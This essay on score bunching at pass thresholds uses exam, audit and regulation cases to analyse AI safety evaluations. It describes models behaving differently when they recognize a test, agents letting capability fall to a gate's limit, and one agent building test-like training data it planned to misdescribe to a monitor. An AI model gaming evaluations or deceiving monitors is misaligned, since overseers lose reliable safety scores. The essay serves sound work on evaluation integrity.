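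Other experiments disagree on whether models behave more safely when they recognize a test. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 open models complied with harmful requests an average of 18.0% of the time with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. If models behaved well only for graders, they should have complied most often when told the situation was real. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that weakening the internal signs of test recognition doubled the rate at which one model carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. When the details were obviously made up, strengthening those signs made models carry out more of the tasks, perhaps because nothing real seemed to be at stake.

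*SayDo* (2026), a study of robot control, shows how hard it is to interpret a single comparison. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Yet the study found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the instruction anyway.

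Counting how often models mention being tested probably understates how often they recognize a test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, but recognized tests more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards. The size of that increase is uncertain, since *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 12.5% to 45.5%, while *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports a rise from 72% to 80%.

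The evidence supports treating test recognition as a real threat to safety scores, but not subtracting a fixed number of points to correct for it. Test recognition also shouldn't cause bunching by itself. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test gains points wherever it starts, so the whole histogram shifts upward and stays smooth at the pass threshold. A smooth histogram is therefore not evidence that the scores reflect how models behave outside tests.

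### Measuring the pile

To estimate excess mass, researchers count the scores in each bin and set aside the bins that the line may have affected. They fit a smooth curve, often a polynomial, to the remaining bins and extend it across the gap. The excess mass is the sum of

observed count − fitted count

over the set-aside bins on the passing side. In the histogram of invented scores near the start, the affected bins run from 87 to 91. A straight line through the others reproduces the smooth distribution in that table, so the excess mass is again 48.

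The estimated excess depends on which bins the researcher leaves out when fitting the line. A researcher who assumed that all the bunching was in the 90 bin would include the 91 bin in the fit. The extra candidates at 91 would raise the line at 90 from 40 to 42.3, and the estimated excess would be only 32. This is a third too low because the line is too high and the surplus at 91 isn't counted.

When people in Anagol and colleagues' simulated tax data couldn't hit the threshold exactly, the conventional method underestimated their response by as much as 50% in some simulations, and in over 90% of them its 95% confidence interval missed the true value. Their alternative, the diffuse bunching model, assumes that each person chooses from incomes scattered at random. It estimates the average distance between those incomes from the spread of the bunching, without setting aside any bins. Among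 small South African companies, those with paid tax advisers bunched more tightly, a difference that the conventional estimates didn't reveal.

If the scores of each developer's saved models are scattered at random, 1.5 points apart on average, only about half of developers will have their lowest passing score within a point of the threshold of 90. Someone looking for a spike at exactly 90 would miss much of the bunching.

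Economists also disagree about how strong the assumptions behind the fitted curve are. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* proves that a pile at a kink can't by itself show how strongly people respond, because any strength of response could produce the same pile given some underlying distribution. The paper re-examined American tax records that earlier work had analysed by assuming a straight line across the gap. For married self-employed people, that assumption gave an elasticity of 1.10, while a more flexible method gave 0.72.

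A notch is easier, because if people can choose freely, the width of the hole beside it shows how far they were willing to move. In the earlier example, the ten-point hole would show that release was worth 100 times the cost coefficient. Friction blurs the edges of real holes, so an estimate for a pass mark still needs assumptions. The paper recommends trying several methods and trusting the result more if they agree. This dispute is mainly about the size of the response, because a tall spike beside a deep hole is good evidence of bunching under almost any reasonable curve.

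### Testing for a jump at the line

Another approach tests only whether the histogram jumps at the line. Researchers often compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who barely passed and barely failed an exam, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. If people can choose their side, the comparison is misleading. The economist Justin McCrary proposed a test for this in 2008. He counts scores in narrow bins, none of which crosses the line, and fits a smooth curve to each side separately, giving the nearest bins the most weight. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves' heights at the line, divided by that logarithm's standard error. A value far from zero is evidence of a jump.

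Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma later developed a version that doesn't need bins. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of scores at or below each value. This curve is steeper where there are more scores, so the test fits it separately on each side of the line and compares the slopes. The researcher or the software must still choose how far from the line to look.

Both tests can miss a broad hump that rises gradually above the line. They can also flag rounding as manipulation. On a test with 40 prompts, the only possible scores near the line are 87.5, 90 and 92.5, and a method that assumes continuous scores may treat those steps as jumps. A test with 500 prompts has steps of 0.2 points, so the problem is much smaller.

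The greater limitation is the number of scores. Suppose scores near the threshold would normally be equally likely to pass or fail, but bunching makes passing twice as likely as failing. A simple count needs about 70 scores near the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The density tests need more because they also have to estimate the slope on each side.

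If 30 model releases had scores spread evenly over 20 points, only about six would fall within two points of the threshold. Five or more of those six would land on the passing side 11% of the time by chance. Companies also change their tests and thresholds from one release to the next, so the scores may not belong in one histogram. A list of released models leaves out those that failed.

An automated search produces far more data. Chen and colleagues' agents scored roughly 150 methods for each winning result, so ten such results would leave about 1,500 scores. If these were spread evenly over 20 points, about 300 would fall within two points of a pass/fail threshold. About 150 of those would normally pass by chance, with a standard error of about 9. Moving 30 candidates from below the threshold to above it would change the split to 180 passing and 120 failing, more than three standard errors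 from even.

Agents build on their earlier methods, so the scores in a search aren't fully independent, and 1,500 of them contain less information than this calculation assumes. But researchers can rerun the search with the line at 85, or with no line. If a pile moves with the line, a quirk of the test probably didn't cause it.

### Telling the causes apart

To find out why scores bunch just above a threshold, researchers need fresh test items and a log that includes failed attempts. The patterns below are predictions from the reasoning above, and a single model may show more than one.

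| Cause | Shape near the line | Result on fresh items | Trace in the run log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement that stops at the line | Pile above, with a hole below in the final scores | Mostly holds, with a small fall from noise | Changes to the model, followed by higher scores on repeated runs |
| Lucky draw | Pile above if developers report only passing runs; smooth if they report every run | Falls back toward the true rate | Many runs of the same or nearly identical models, ending at the first pass |
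| Selective re-marking | Hole in the re-marked range and a pile directly above it | Falls if an independent grader marks all the responses once | Second marks for the near-failures but not for other models |
| Test-specific training | Pile if training stops at the line; otherwise a general shift upward | Holds on new items in the same style, falls on items in a different style | Training data that resemble the test |
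| Test recognition | No jump, because scores shift at every level | Holds on items that look like a test; may change on realistic ones | Sometimes remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, often nothing |

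## What happened at cutoffs in exams and in regulation?

A cluster of results just past a threshold looks much the same whether people improved, got lucky or altered the record. In some schools and regulated industries, researchers could tell which had happened because someone measured the same thing twice or the rules changed. The cluster was largely false in New York's school exams and in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In English emergency departments, a similar cluster came with fewer deaths.

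### Teachers marking their own schools' exams

High school students in New York State take the Regents Examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s, a student needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects to earn the standard diploma. At first, a score of 55 was enough for a lower diploma, which the state was phasing out. Both cutoffs were floor gates with a notch, because one more point could decide whether a student graduated.

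Teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. State guidelines required them to re-mark a maths or science paper that had scored between 60 and 64, but not one that had scored 66. Principals could also ask them to re-mark papers that had scored between 50 and 54.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied about 1.6 million core exams taken by some 515,000 New York City students from 2003–04 to 2009–10. They used only each student's first attempt in a subject, so that retakes could not cause bunching. They fitted a curve to the distribution of scores to estimate how many more or fewer scores than expected fell around each cutoff.

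Tax researchers usually have to guess how far bunching spreads around a threshold, but Dee and colleagues could work it out from the exams' marking rules. On a maths paper, a teacher could usually add exactly enough partial credit to reach 65. On an English paper, one more essay point typically raised the final score by four, so a 63 became a 67. They therefore looked for a surplus of scores at exactly 65 in maths and science, and over a range of up to four points above it in English and history.

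By one estimate, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all the exams. The shortfall of scores below each cutoff was about the same size as the excess above it.

Students could not have produced this pattern by aiming for a bare pass, because the number of points needed for a 65 varied from exam to exam and only the markers had the chart that converted points into final scores. Markers knew the cutoff and how many points a student was missing. In the terms of the tax studies, students faced a great deal of friction in hitting the cutoff, while markers faced very little.

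Dee and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the second marking simply corrected mistakes. In maths and science, almost all of the surplus was at exactly 55 and 65, whereas honest corrections would also have lifted some papers a few points beyond the cutoff. In English, an extra essay point would take a paper from 60 to 64, so if teachers had been correcting mistakes throughout that range, these papers would have partly filled the gap at 64. But the gap at 64 was, if anything, slightly deeper than at 61 to 63. Teachers seem to have left papers that scored 60 alone because they needed two changes to pass.

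Two comparisons also suggest that the marking caused the bunching. Younger pupils in New York City took maths and English tests with important cutoffs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their scores showed no jump at the cutoffs. A chemistry exam in June 2001 had only multiple-choice questions, and its scores still jumped at 55 and 65, but by much less than in similar exams with written answers. Markers can presumably give an essay the benefit of the doubt more easily than they can change an answer the student has ticked.

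### Why the teachers did it

The evidence doesn't support the idea that teachers inflated scores because of pressure on their schools. In 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began rating schools on these results, teachers inflated about 60% of borderline scores. From 2008 to 2010, with both rating systems in place, they inflated about 42%. Teachers inflated 44.1% of borderline scores at schools that had missed their federal targets the year before, and 43.8% at schools that had met them.

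Staff bonuses don't explain the score inflation either. In a randomized experiment, some schools could earn bonuses that depended partly on Regents pass rates. Teachers at those schools inflated 41% of borderline scores, compared with 44% at the schools without bonuses. Teachers also inflated scores in subjects students didn't need for graduation, such as physics.

Dee and colleagues think the most likely motive was to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Score inflation occurred throughout the city, but its rate varied from about 24% of borderline scores at a school near the bottom of the range to about 56% at one near the top. It also varied between subjects within the same school and seems to have depended on the teachers. Where all of a subject's teachers had changed, the estimates suggest that past inflation barely predicted later inflation.

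Teachers were less likely to raise a borderline score if the student had a record of absences or bad behaviour, or if the student was Black or Hispanic.

Teachers who looked again at a 64 had no financial motive, so removing bonuses may not remove the bunching when designing a gate for AI models. By analogy, an honest evaluator with nothing to gain might look again at a model's failing answers because they believe it basically deserves to pass.

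### What ended the inflation

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the suspicious scores. That May the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers that had narrowly failed. In October it ruled that, from January 2013, teachers could no longer mark their own students' exams. New York City prepared for the change by having 164 of its 330 high schools send their June 2012 papers to central locations, where teachers from other schools marked them.

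The table shows the share of borderline scores at the 65 cutoff that teachers inflated, separately for schools that joined the 2012 trial and schools that didn't.

| June exams | Marking rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks; re-scoring allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school marks; no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in trial schools only; no re-scoring | 0.4% | 12.3% |
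| 2013 | Central marking everywhere; no re-scoring | About zero | About zero |

The ban on re-scoring cut the inflation by roughly 80%, even though the same teachers went on marking the same schools' papers. Some of them evidently still raised scores during the first marking, because the rest of the inflation disappeared only when teachers from other schools took over. The 2012 results are especially useful because the two groups of schools were under different rules at the same time. Inflation stayed at about 12% in schools that still marked their own papers, while in the trial schools it fell to a level that Dee and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

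The city did not choose the trial schools at random, although Dee and colleagues found no sign that it had favoured a particular kind of school. They also can't say whether central marking alone would have been enough, because no school tried it while re-scoring was still allowed.

Neither reform changed the cutoff of 65 or what a student stood to lose by missing it, yet the bunching seen in 2010 had disappeared by 2013. The cutoff gave people a reason to change scores, but bunching also required markers who sympathised with the student and had a chance to act on that sympathy.

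### What a false pass did to the students

To estimate how inflated scores affected students, Dee and colleagues compared students who scored close to the cutoff with students who scored higher, and measured how the gap between them changed after the reforms. They conclude that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking the courses required for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. The second estimate is much less precise, with a standard error of 5.1 points.

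Their figures imply that, of every 100 students whose scores teachers would have inflated under the old rules, about 50 would have retaken the exam, passed and graduated without the inflated score. About 23 would not have graduated either way. About 17 would have graduated only with the inflated score. The remaining 10 or so would have been better off failing, because they would then have studied more, passed on a later attempt and gone on to advanced courses.

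Across the city, the inflation produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year. Whether this was good depends partly on the purpose of a diploma. If a diploma mainly gives students opportunities, the inflation helped more students than it hurt. But if employers rely on diplomas as proof of knowledge, each false pass makes them slightly less reliable, an effect Dee and colleagues had no way to measure.

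The argument that leniency did some good in New York has little force for AI safety tests, because a false pass would put much of the risk on people other than the developer. The New York student got the diploma but also bore most of the loss from not learning the material. If a model falsely passes, its developer gets the revenue, while the model's users and the people whom others harm with it bear much of the risk.

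### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A pollution limit is a maximum, so bunching appears just below it. Since 1996, the most polluting industrial plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

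On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But a plant that disliked an honest auditor could hire another. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a complete set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

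Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, moved 233 of them at random to a new system for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
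- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeats backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

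Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants still under the old system. The auditors of those plants didn't know this would happen, so their reports show how they behaved when they expected nobody to check.

The contrast was largest for particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in smoke, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the backchecks found that 59% were. Auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range.

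These numbers imply that at least 52 of every 93 passing reports were wrong. A regulator who believed every audit would have judged at most 48% of the plants correctly, compared with 59% for one who ignored the audits and assumed every plant was over the limit. Duflo and colleagues gave priority to backchecking plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the sample was not fully random and the exact percentages may not hold for the whole state.

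The backchecks were widely scattered, which rules out two innocent explanations for the pile just below the limit. One is that plants cleaned up until they were just within the limit and then stopped, as the theory of a single pass mark predicts. The other is that the government set the limit at a level most plants could only just meet. In either case, the backchecks would have piled up below the limit too.

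The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Measuring air pollution is expensive, so an auditor could save money by writing down a figure slightly under the limit for every plant, clean or dirty. A narrow pass was also less likely to attract attention than a false claim of very low pollution. The cluster of readings just under the limit therefore hid clean plants as well as dirty ones, and a plant that had spent money on better filters got no credit for it.

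False passes also occurred with other pollutants, though particulates were an extreme case. Across all the air and water pollutants in the study, 56% of the backcheck readings at these plants were within the limits, but the auditors reported 85% as compliant. About 29% of all readings were therefore false passes.

### What changed the auditors' reports

The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. For particulates, the share of audit readings in the band just below the limit fell from 73% to 39%. In backchecks of the same group of plants, the share was 14%, so some bunching remained after the reform.

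Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. They reported higher pollution to the regulator for plants the researchers had assigned to them than for plants that had chosen and paid them, so recruiting more honest firms can't fully explain why the reports became more truthful.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They doubt that any would have worked well alone. Without backchecks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. If backchecks had been added without random assignment, plants would still have chosen their auditors, who would therefore have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

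The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the new system. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus itself helped, but its timing was not random, and something else could have changed between the two years.

### Honest readings and cleaner plants

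About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and air pollution hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine, but capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11.

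The share of readings within the limit rose from 57% by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Almost all of the improvement came from plants that had been far over the limit and stayed over it.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The law set a single limit, but the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding it slightly. Fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were that severe for readings up to one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Once the audits became accurate, a plant at twelve times the limit therefore had good reason to clean up, while one at 1.2 times had very little.

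Accurate measurement removed most of the false passes, but it did not bring those plants under the limit. Plants cut their pollution where the penalties made it worthwhile, and enforcement mattered more than the official limit. Similarly, an AI company that starts reporting accurate safety scores would have little reason to improve a model that scores 88 against a pass mark of 90 if failing had no consequences.

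Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant for about $1,300 in costs, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. According to their research summary, the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Effort that goes to the borderline cases

A cutoff can also distort what people do even when nobody alters the record. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) studied Chicago schools after two reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set proficiency level. The city introduced one in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act introduced the other in 2002. A school gained nothing under these rules by helping pupils who were sure to pass or had little chance of passing soon.

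After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose among fifth-graders in the middle of the ability range. The weakest pupils did no better than before, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that where the pass mark was set influenced which pupils teachers spent time on.

Developers in the earlier worked example likewise gave up on models that started too far below the cutoff. In Chicago, the problem was in the scores that didn't change. The gains in the middle may well have been real, so checking individual scores for cheating would have found nothing wrong.

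Something similar could happen within a single AI model if its safety test covers several kinds of harm. Suppose the test has ten categories, each with a pass mark of 90, and the developer wants to report as many passes as possible. The developer then has reason to work on a category that scores 87 but not on one that scores 40, although the model probably does more harm in the lower-scoring category. Requiring all ten categories to pass removes this incentive, because the developer can't neglect any of them. But if raising the score of 40 to 90 looks hopeless, the developer may decide that no category is worth the effort.

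### Products designed to a limit

Carmakers in the United States have designed cars around a tax threshold, much as carmakers in Chile did with panel trucks. The American "gas guzzler" tax on cars with poor fuel economy is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon, $1,000 for one rated slightly lower, and rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that carmakers' ratings tended to fall just on the favourable side of such steps. They found the same pattern around the points where rounding raises the whole number on a car's window label, so making a better impression on buyers can be enough to cause bunching.

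A carmaker can gain a few tenths of a mile per gallon with small changes to a car's weight, tyres or engine settings. If these changes also work on the road, the improvement is real but tiny compared with the reward. Going from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about two gallons of fuel over 10,000 miles, but it also saves $1,000 in tax.

Export controls on AI chips are an example of a ceiling gate. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, met both conditions, with a data link of 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992.

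Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a link of only 400 gigabytes per second. The restriction applied only to chips that met both conditions, so slowing the link was enough to exempt the A800, even though its processing score was still above 4,800.

A year later the government dropped the condition on link speed and set lower limits on processing. For a chip the size of the H20, Nvidia's next model for China, the restrictions began at a score of 2,400. The H20 scored 2,368, 1.3% below that threshold.

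The H20 was much slower at calculation than Nvidia's best chips, so the rule did limit what it measured. But the processing score didn't count memory speed, which often limits how quickly a language model can generate text. The H20's memory was faster than that of the H100, a restricted chip with a far higher score. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 as well. Nvidia's filing to US financial regulators described the new requirement in terms of memory speed and link speed, so the government had changed what it measured as well as the threshold.

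No one falsified anything in these cases. An inspector who tested an H20 would have confirmed its score of 2,368. Independent marking, which worked well in New York, would have made no difference, because the scores were accurate but did not measure what the rule was meant to control.

### A waiting-time target that may have saved lives

Bunching can also come with a large benefit. In 2004 the English National Health Service began requiring its emergency departments to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a share later lowered to 95%. Managers risked being fired for missing the target, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

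Many hospital waits ended just before the four-hour mark. Some ways of meeting the four-hour target did nothing for patients. Bevan and Hood reported that hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Admitting a patient also met the target, even if the patient didn't need a bed.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used the bunching of patients at the waiting-time target to estimate how long they would have waited without it. The paper found that the target shortened time in the emergency department by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Deaths fell by 14%, although the changes in treatment and admissions might look like gaming on their own.

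The extra admissions could themselves have saved lives, if doctors would otherwise have sent some seriously ill patients home. In an article for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. Deaths fell more in groups whose waits had shortened more, but not in groups with larger increases in admissions. They consider this strong evidence that the shorter waits reduced deaths, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove cause and effect.

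Later research fits this explanation. *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*, an article on the trade news site HealthExec, describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England from 2016 to 2018. The study found about one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. This, too, is a correlation, and hospitals with long delays may have other problems that raise the death rate.

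The 14% estimate is less certain than the pile, which is visible in the records, because researchers have to estimate how many deaths would have occurred without the target. But deaths are much harder to misreport than waiting times, and this policy set no target for deaths that would have given hospitals a reason to misreport them.

### What separated false passes from real gains

The cases differ most in what someone had to do to get a result across the cutoff. A New York teacher had to add a point to an essay, and an auditor in Gujarat had to write down a number. Neither changed what the student knew or how much the plant emitted. To meet the four-hour target, a hospital usually had to do something for the patient sooner. There were ways around this, such as the ambulance queues, but the fall in deaths suggests that they did not cause most of the bunching.

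The false passes were also easy to produce because the person recording the result wanted it to be a pass. Teachers cared about their students, and auditors wanted to keep their clients. In both cases the bunching shrank when someone with less interest in the result recorded or checked it. The severity of the formal punishment seems to have mattered less. Gujarat could already take away an auditor's licence for a false report, but auditors had little to fear while nobody repeated their measurements.

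Accurate recording was enough to make a cutoff work only where the measure was close to what people cared about. Nvidia's chips stayed below the processing limit but kept their fast memory, which the limit did not cover. Chicago's schools raised the number of proficient pupils, but the weakest pupils did not improve. The English target worked better partly because long waits in an emergency department can endanger patients, so even a manager who cared only about the target had to reduce a source of harm.

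A safety score for an AI model is more like an exam mark than a waiting time. A bad answer to a test prompt hurts nobody, and a developer can raise the score without making the model behave better. Often the developer also writes the test, runs it and chooses the grader, which makes the recorded result easy to influence. So the New York and Gujarat cases look like closer parallels than the English one. But they involve people under human pressures, and they can't show how often AI developers or automated systems would do the same.

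Gruber and colleagues could tell that the four-hour target had helped because hospitals kept records of deaths, which were not part of the target. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a record of harmful behaviour in real use, from a source other than the test used to decide whether to release the model.

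## Have automatically optimized AI systems landed close to the line?

Some have, although those lines limited the side effects of safety training and were not pass marks for safety. The main evidence is an August 2026 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that make models safer. On one test, the scores of five of the ten winning models fell by most of the amount the rules allowed. In each of two larger runs, the winner only just met a limit on needless refusals. These dozen winners show where the selected models ended up, but not whether results bunch at the line across a whole search.

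### A search that ranked safety and only checked ability

Each search dealt with one of ten failings, such as deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, or giving in to a jailbreak (a harmful request worded to get around a model's refusals). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short description of a new method, and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model.

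For each safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions, a separate evaluator worked out how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, which penalizes a method for neglecting any one benchmark. Closing 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 17%, whereas the ordinary average is 34%.

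A leaderboard ranked the methods by this score, while general ability counted only as a pass or a fail. Two methods that passed and made the model equally safe ranked the same, even if one lowered the model's ability by 10 points and the other by 1. Wherever giving up a little ability could make the model a little safer, an agent therefore had a reason to keep giving up ability until the model barely passed, as complementary slackness predicts.

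The same reasoning applies to a pass mark for safety with the two roles swapped, but this experiment tested only a capability gate.

### How far ability could fall

The gate used 300 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell wholly below the untrained model's. That rule never states how large a drop it allows, but the allowance follows from the number of prompts. If a model gets about 70% of 200 prompts right, half the width of its interval is

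1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6.4 points. Two intervals of this width stop overlapping when the scores are about 12.7 points apart. The exact figure is nearer 13, because the interval widens slightly as accuracy falls towards 50%. For a model that starts at 85%, it is about 11. Chen and colleagues likewise put the line at roughly 11 to 13 points, and describe the gate as ruling out a collapse in ability without certifying that ability is unchanged.

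Requiring two intervals to separate before counting a drop as real is more lenient than an ordinary 5% significance test, which checks whether the difference between two scores is larger than chance would explain. At 70% accuracy, that test would flag a drop of a little over 9 points, even if it treated the two models' results as independent. Because both models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could probably detect even smaller drops. The gate therefore let through some losses that the significance test would have flagged.

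### What the winning models lost

| Test | Change in the ten winning models |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Level or higher in eight |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Level or higher in seven; down 10.0 points for reward hacking and 5.0 for social bias |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Down in all ten, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five |

All of these drops were small enough to pass. The five largest losses in instruction-following came from the searches on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. With the line at 11 to 13 points, each of these five losses was roughly three-quarters of the allowed drop or more.

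One reading is that the search let ability fall toward the floor because the gate allowed it. The agents' instructions described the gate, saying that ability had to stay above a floor. One agent added a note to the shared survey of research about a way to "buy back capability margin" using few resources. About 63% of proposed methods included a component meant to preserve the model's general abilities, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

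In one of the cases of cheating, an agent built training data that copied the format of IFEval and planned to describe it to the monitor as generic. IFEval was part of the gate but did not affect an agent's rank, so the agent had nothing to gain from this unless it might otherwise have failed the gate.

But the winner could end up close to the limit without an agent aiming for it. Each search scored roughly 150 methods and picked the safest one that passed. If the safer methods also tended to damage instruction-following more, this selection alone would favour a winner close to the limit.

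Alternatively, this kind of safety training may lower a small model's instruction-following by about 10 points wherever the line is. A model that has learned to resist pressure from users may also start to ignore some legitimate instructions. To prevent this, the best deception method trained the model to obey harmless formatting instructions, using the kinds of constraint that IFEval checks, but deception was still among the five searches with the largest losses.

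The human comparison gives this reading some support. Chen and colleagues also tested 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who couldn't revise them after seeing a result. Some of those ideas failed the capability check, so an idea could reduce a model's ability this much or more even when its author had no chance to work up to the line.

Under either reading, the losses might look slightly larger on new prompts because of regression to the mean.

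The drops for all the scored methods among the 1,601 proposed, including the rejected ones, would help decide between these readings. If agents adjusted their methods to stay within the limit, there should be unusually many drops just below 11 to 13 points and unusually few just above. If the drops are a natural side effect of the training, they should spread smoothly across the limit. A smooth spread with only the winning methods near the limit would suggest that selection put them there.

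An even better test would be to repeat the searches with a looser gate, such as one allowing a 20-point drop. If the winners' losses stayed at around 10 points, the old gate had little effect on them. If the losses grew to nearly 20, the old gate had been limiting them. Tightening the gate would be less informative, because the winners' losses would have to shrink whether or not the old gate had been limiting them.

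### Two winners at a limit on refusals

Two larger runs give better evidence, because Chen and colleagues reported the rejected models' scores. Twelve agents worked for seven days on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, which have 32 billion and 72 billion parameters respectively. Both groups tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The safety scores came from Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model makes up adversarial conversations to draw bad behaviour out of another, and a judge rates the conversations.

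The judge also rated over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A submission failed if the entire 95% interval around its average rating was above a threshold based on the untrained model.

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions that passed every gate | 267 | 137 |
| Best safety score that passed | 21.61 | 38.66 |
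| Winner's over-refusal interval | 1.024 to 1.071 | 1.004 to 1.030 |
| Over-refusal line | 1.024 | 1.005 |
| Best safety score rejected | 48.02 | 54.42 |

In both runs, the lower end of the winner's interval only just reached the line. The 72B winner's margin was 0.001, far smaller than the noise in the rating. That winner would have a close to even chance of failing a fresh audit of the same size.

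The rejected submissions show that the gate determined which model won. On the 32B model, every submission that scored between 21.61 and 48.02 failed on over-refusal. On the 72B model, all twelve submissions that scored higher than the winner were rejected at least partly for over-refusal. The agents achieved higher safety scores only by making the model refuse more.

A smaller experiment on jailbreaks showed the same trade-off. On one benchmark, HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal gate closed 80.1% of the safety gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the 58% floor.

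Two winners at the line are not enough to show bunching. The 267 and 137 passing submissions might cluster near the limit or lie well inside it, and measuring each one's distance from its own run's limit would show which. The practical harm to users also looks small. The 32B winner's average over-refusal rating was 1.047 on a scale that starts at 1, while the best-scoring rejected model averaged 1.871. In this case, landing on the line meant that a strict gate had kept out noticeably less helpful models.

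### A run on a much stronger model

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours, again using Petri to score all ten failings together.

Chen and colleagues set several gates for this run, rejecting a solution if it significantly worsened any of the ten failings, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognize an evaluation, which could inflate its safety score.

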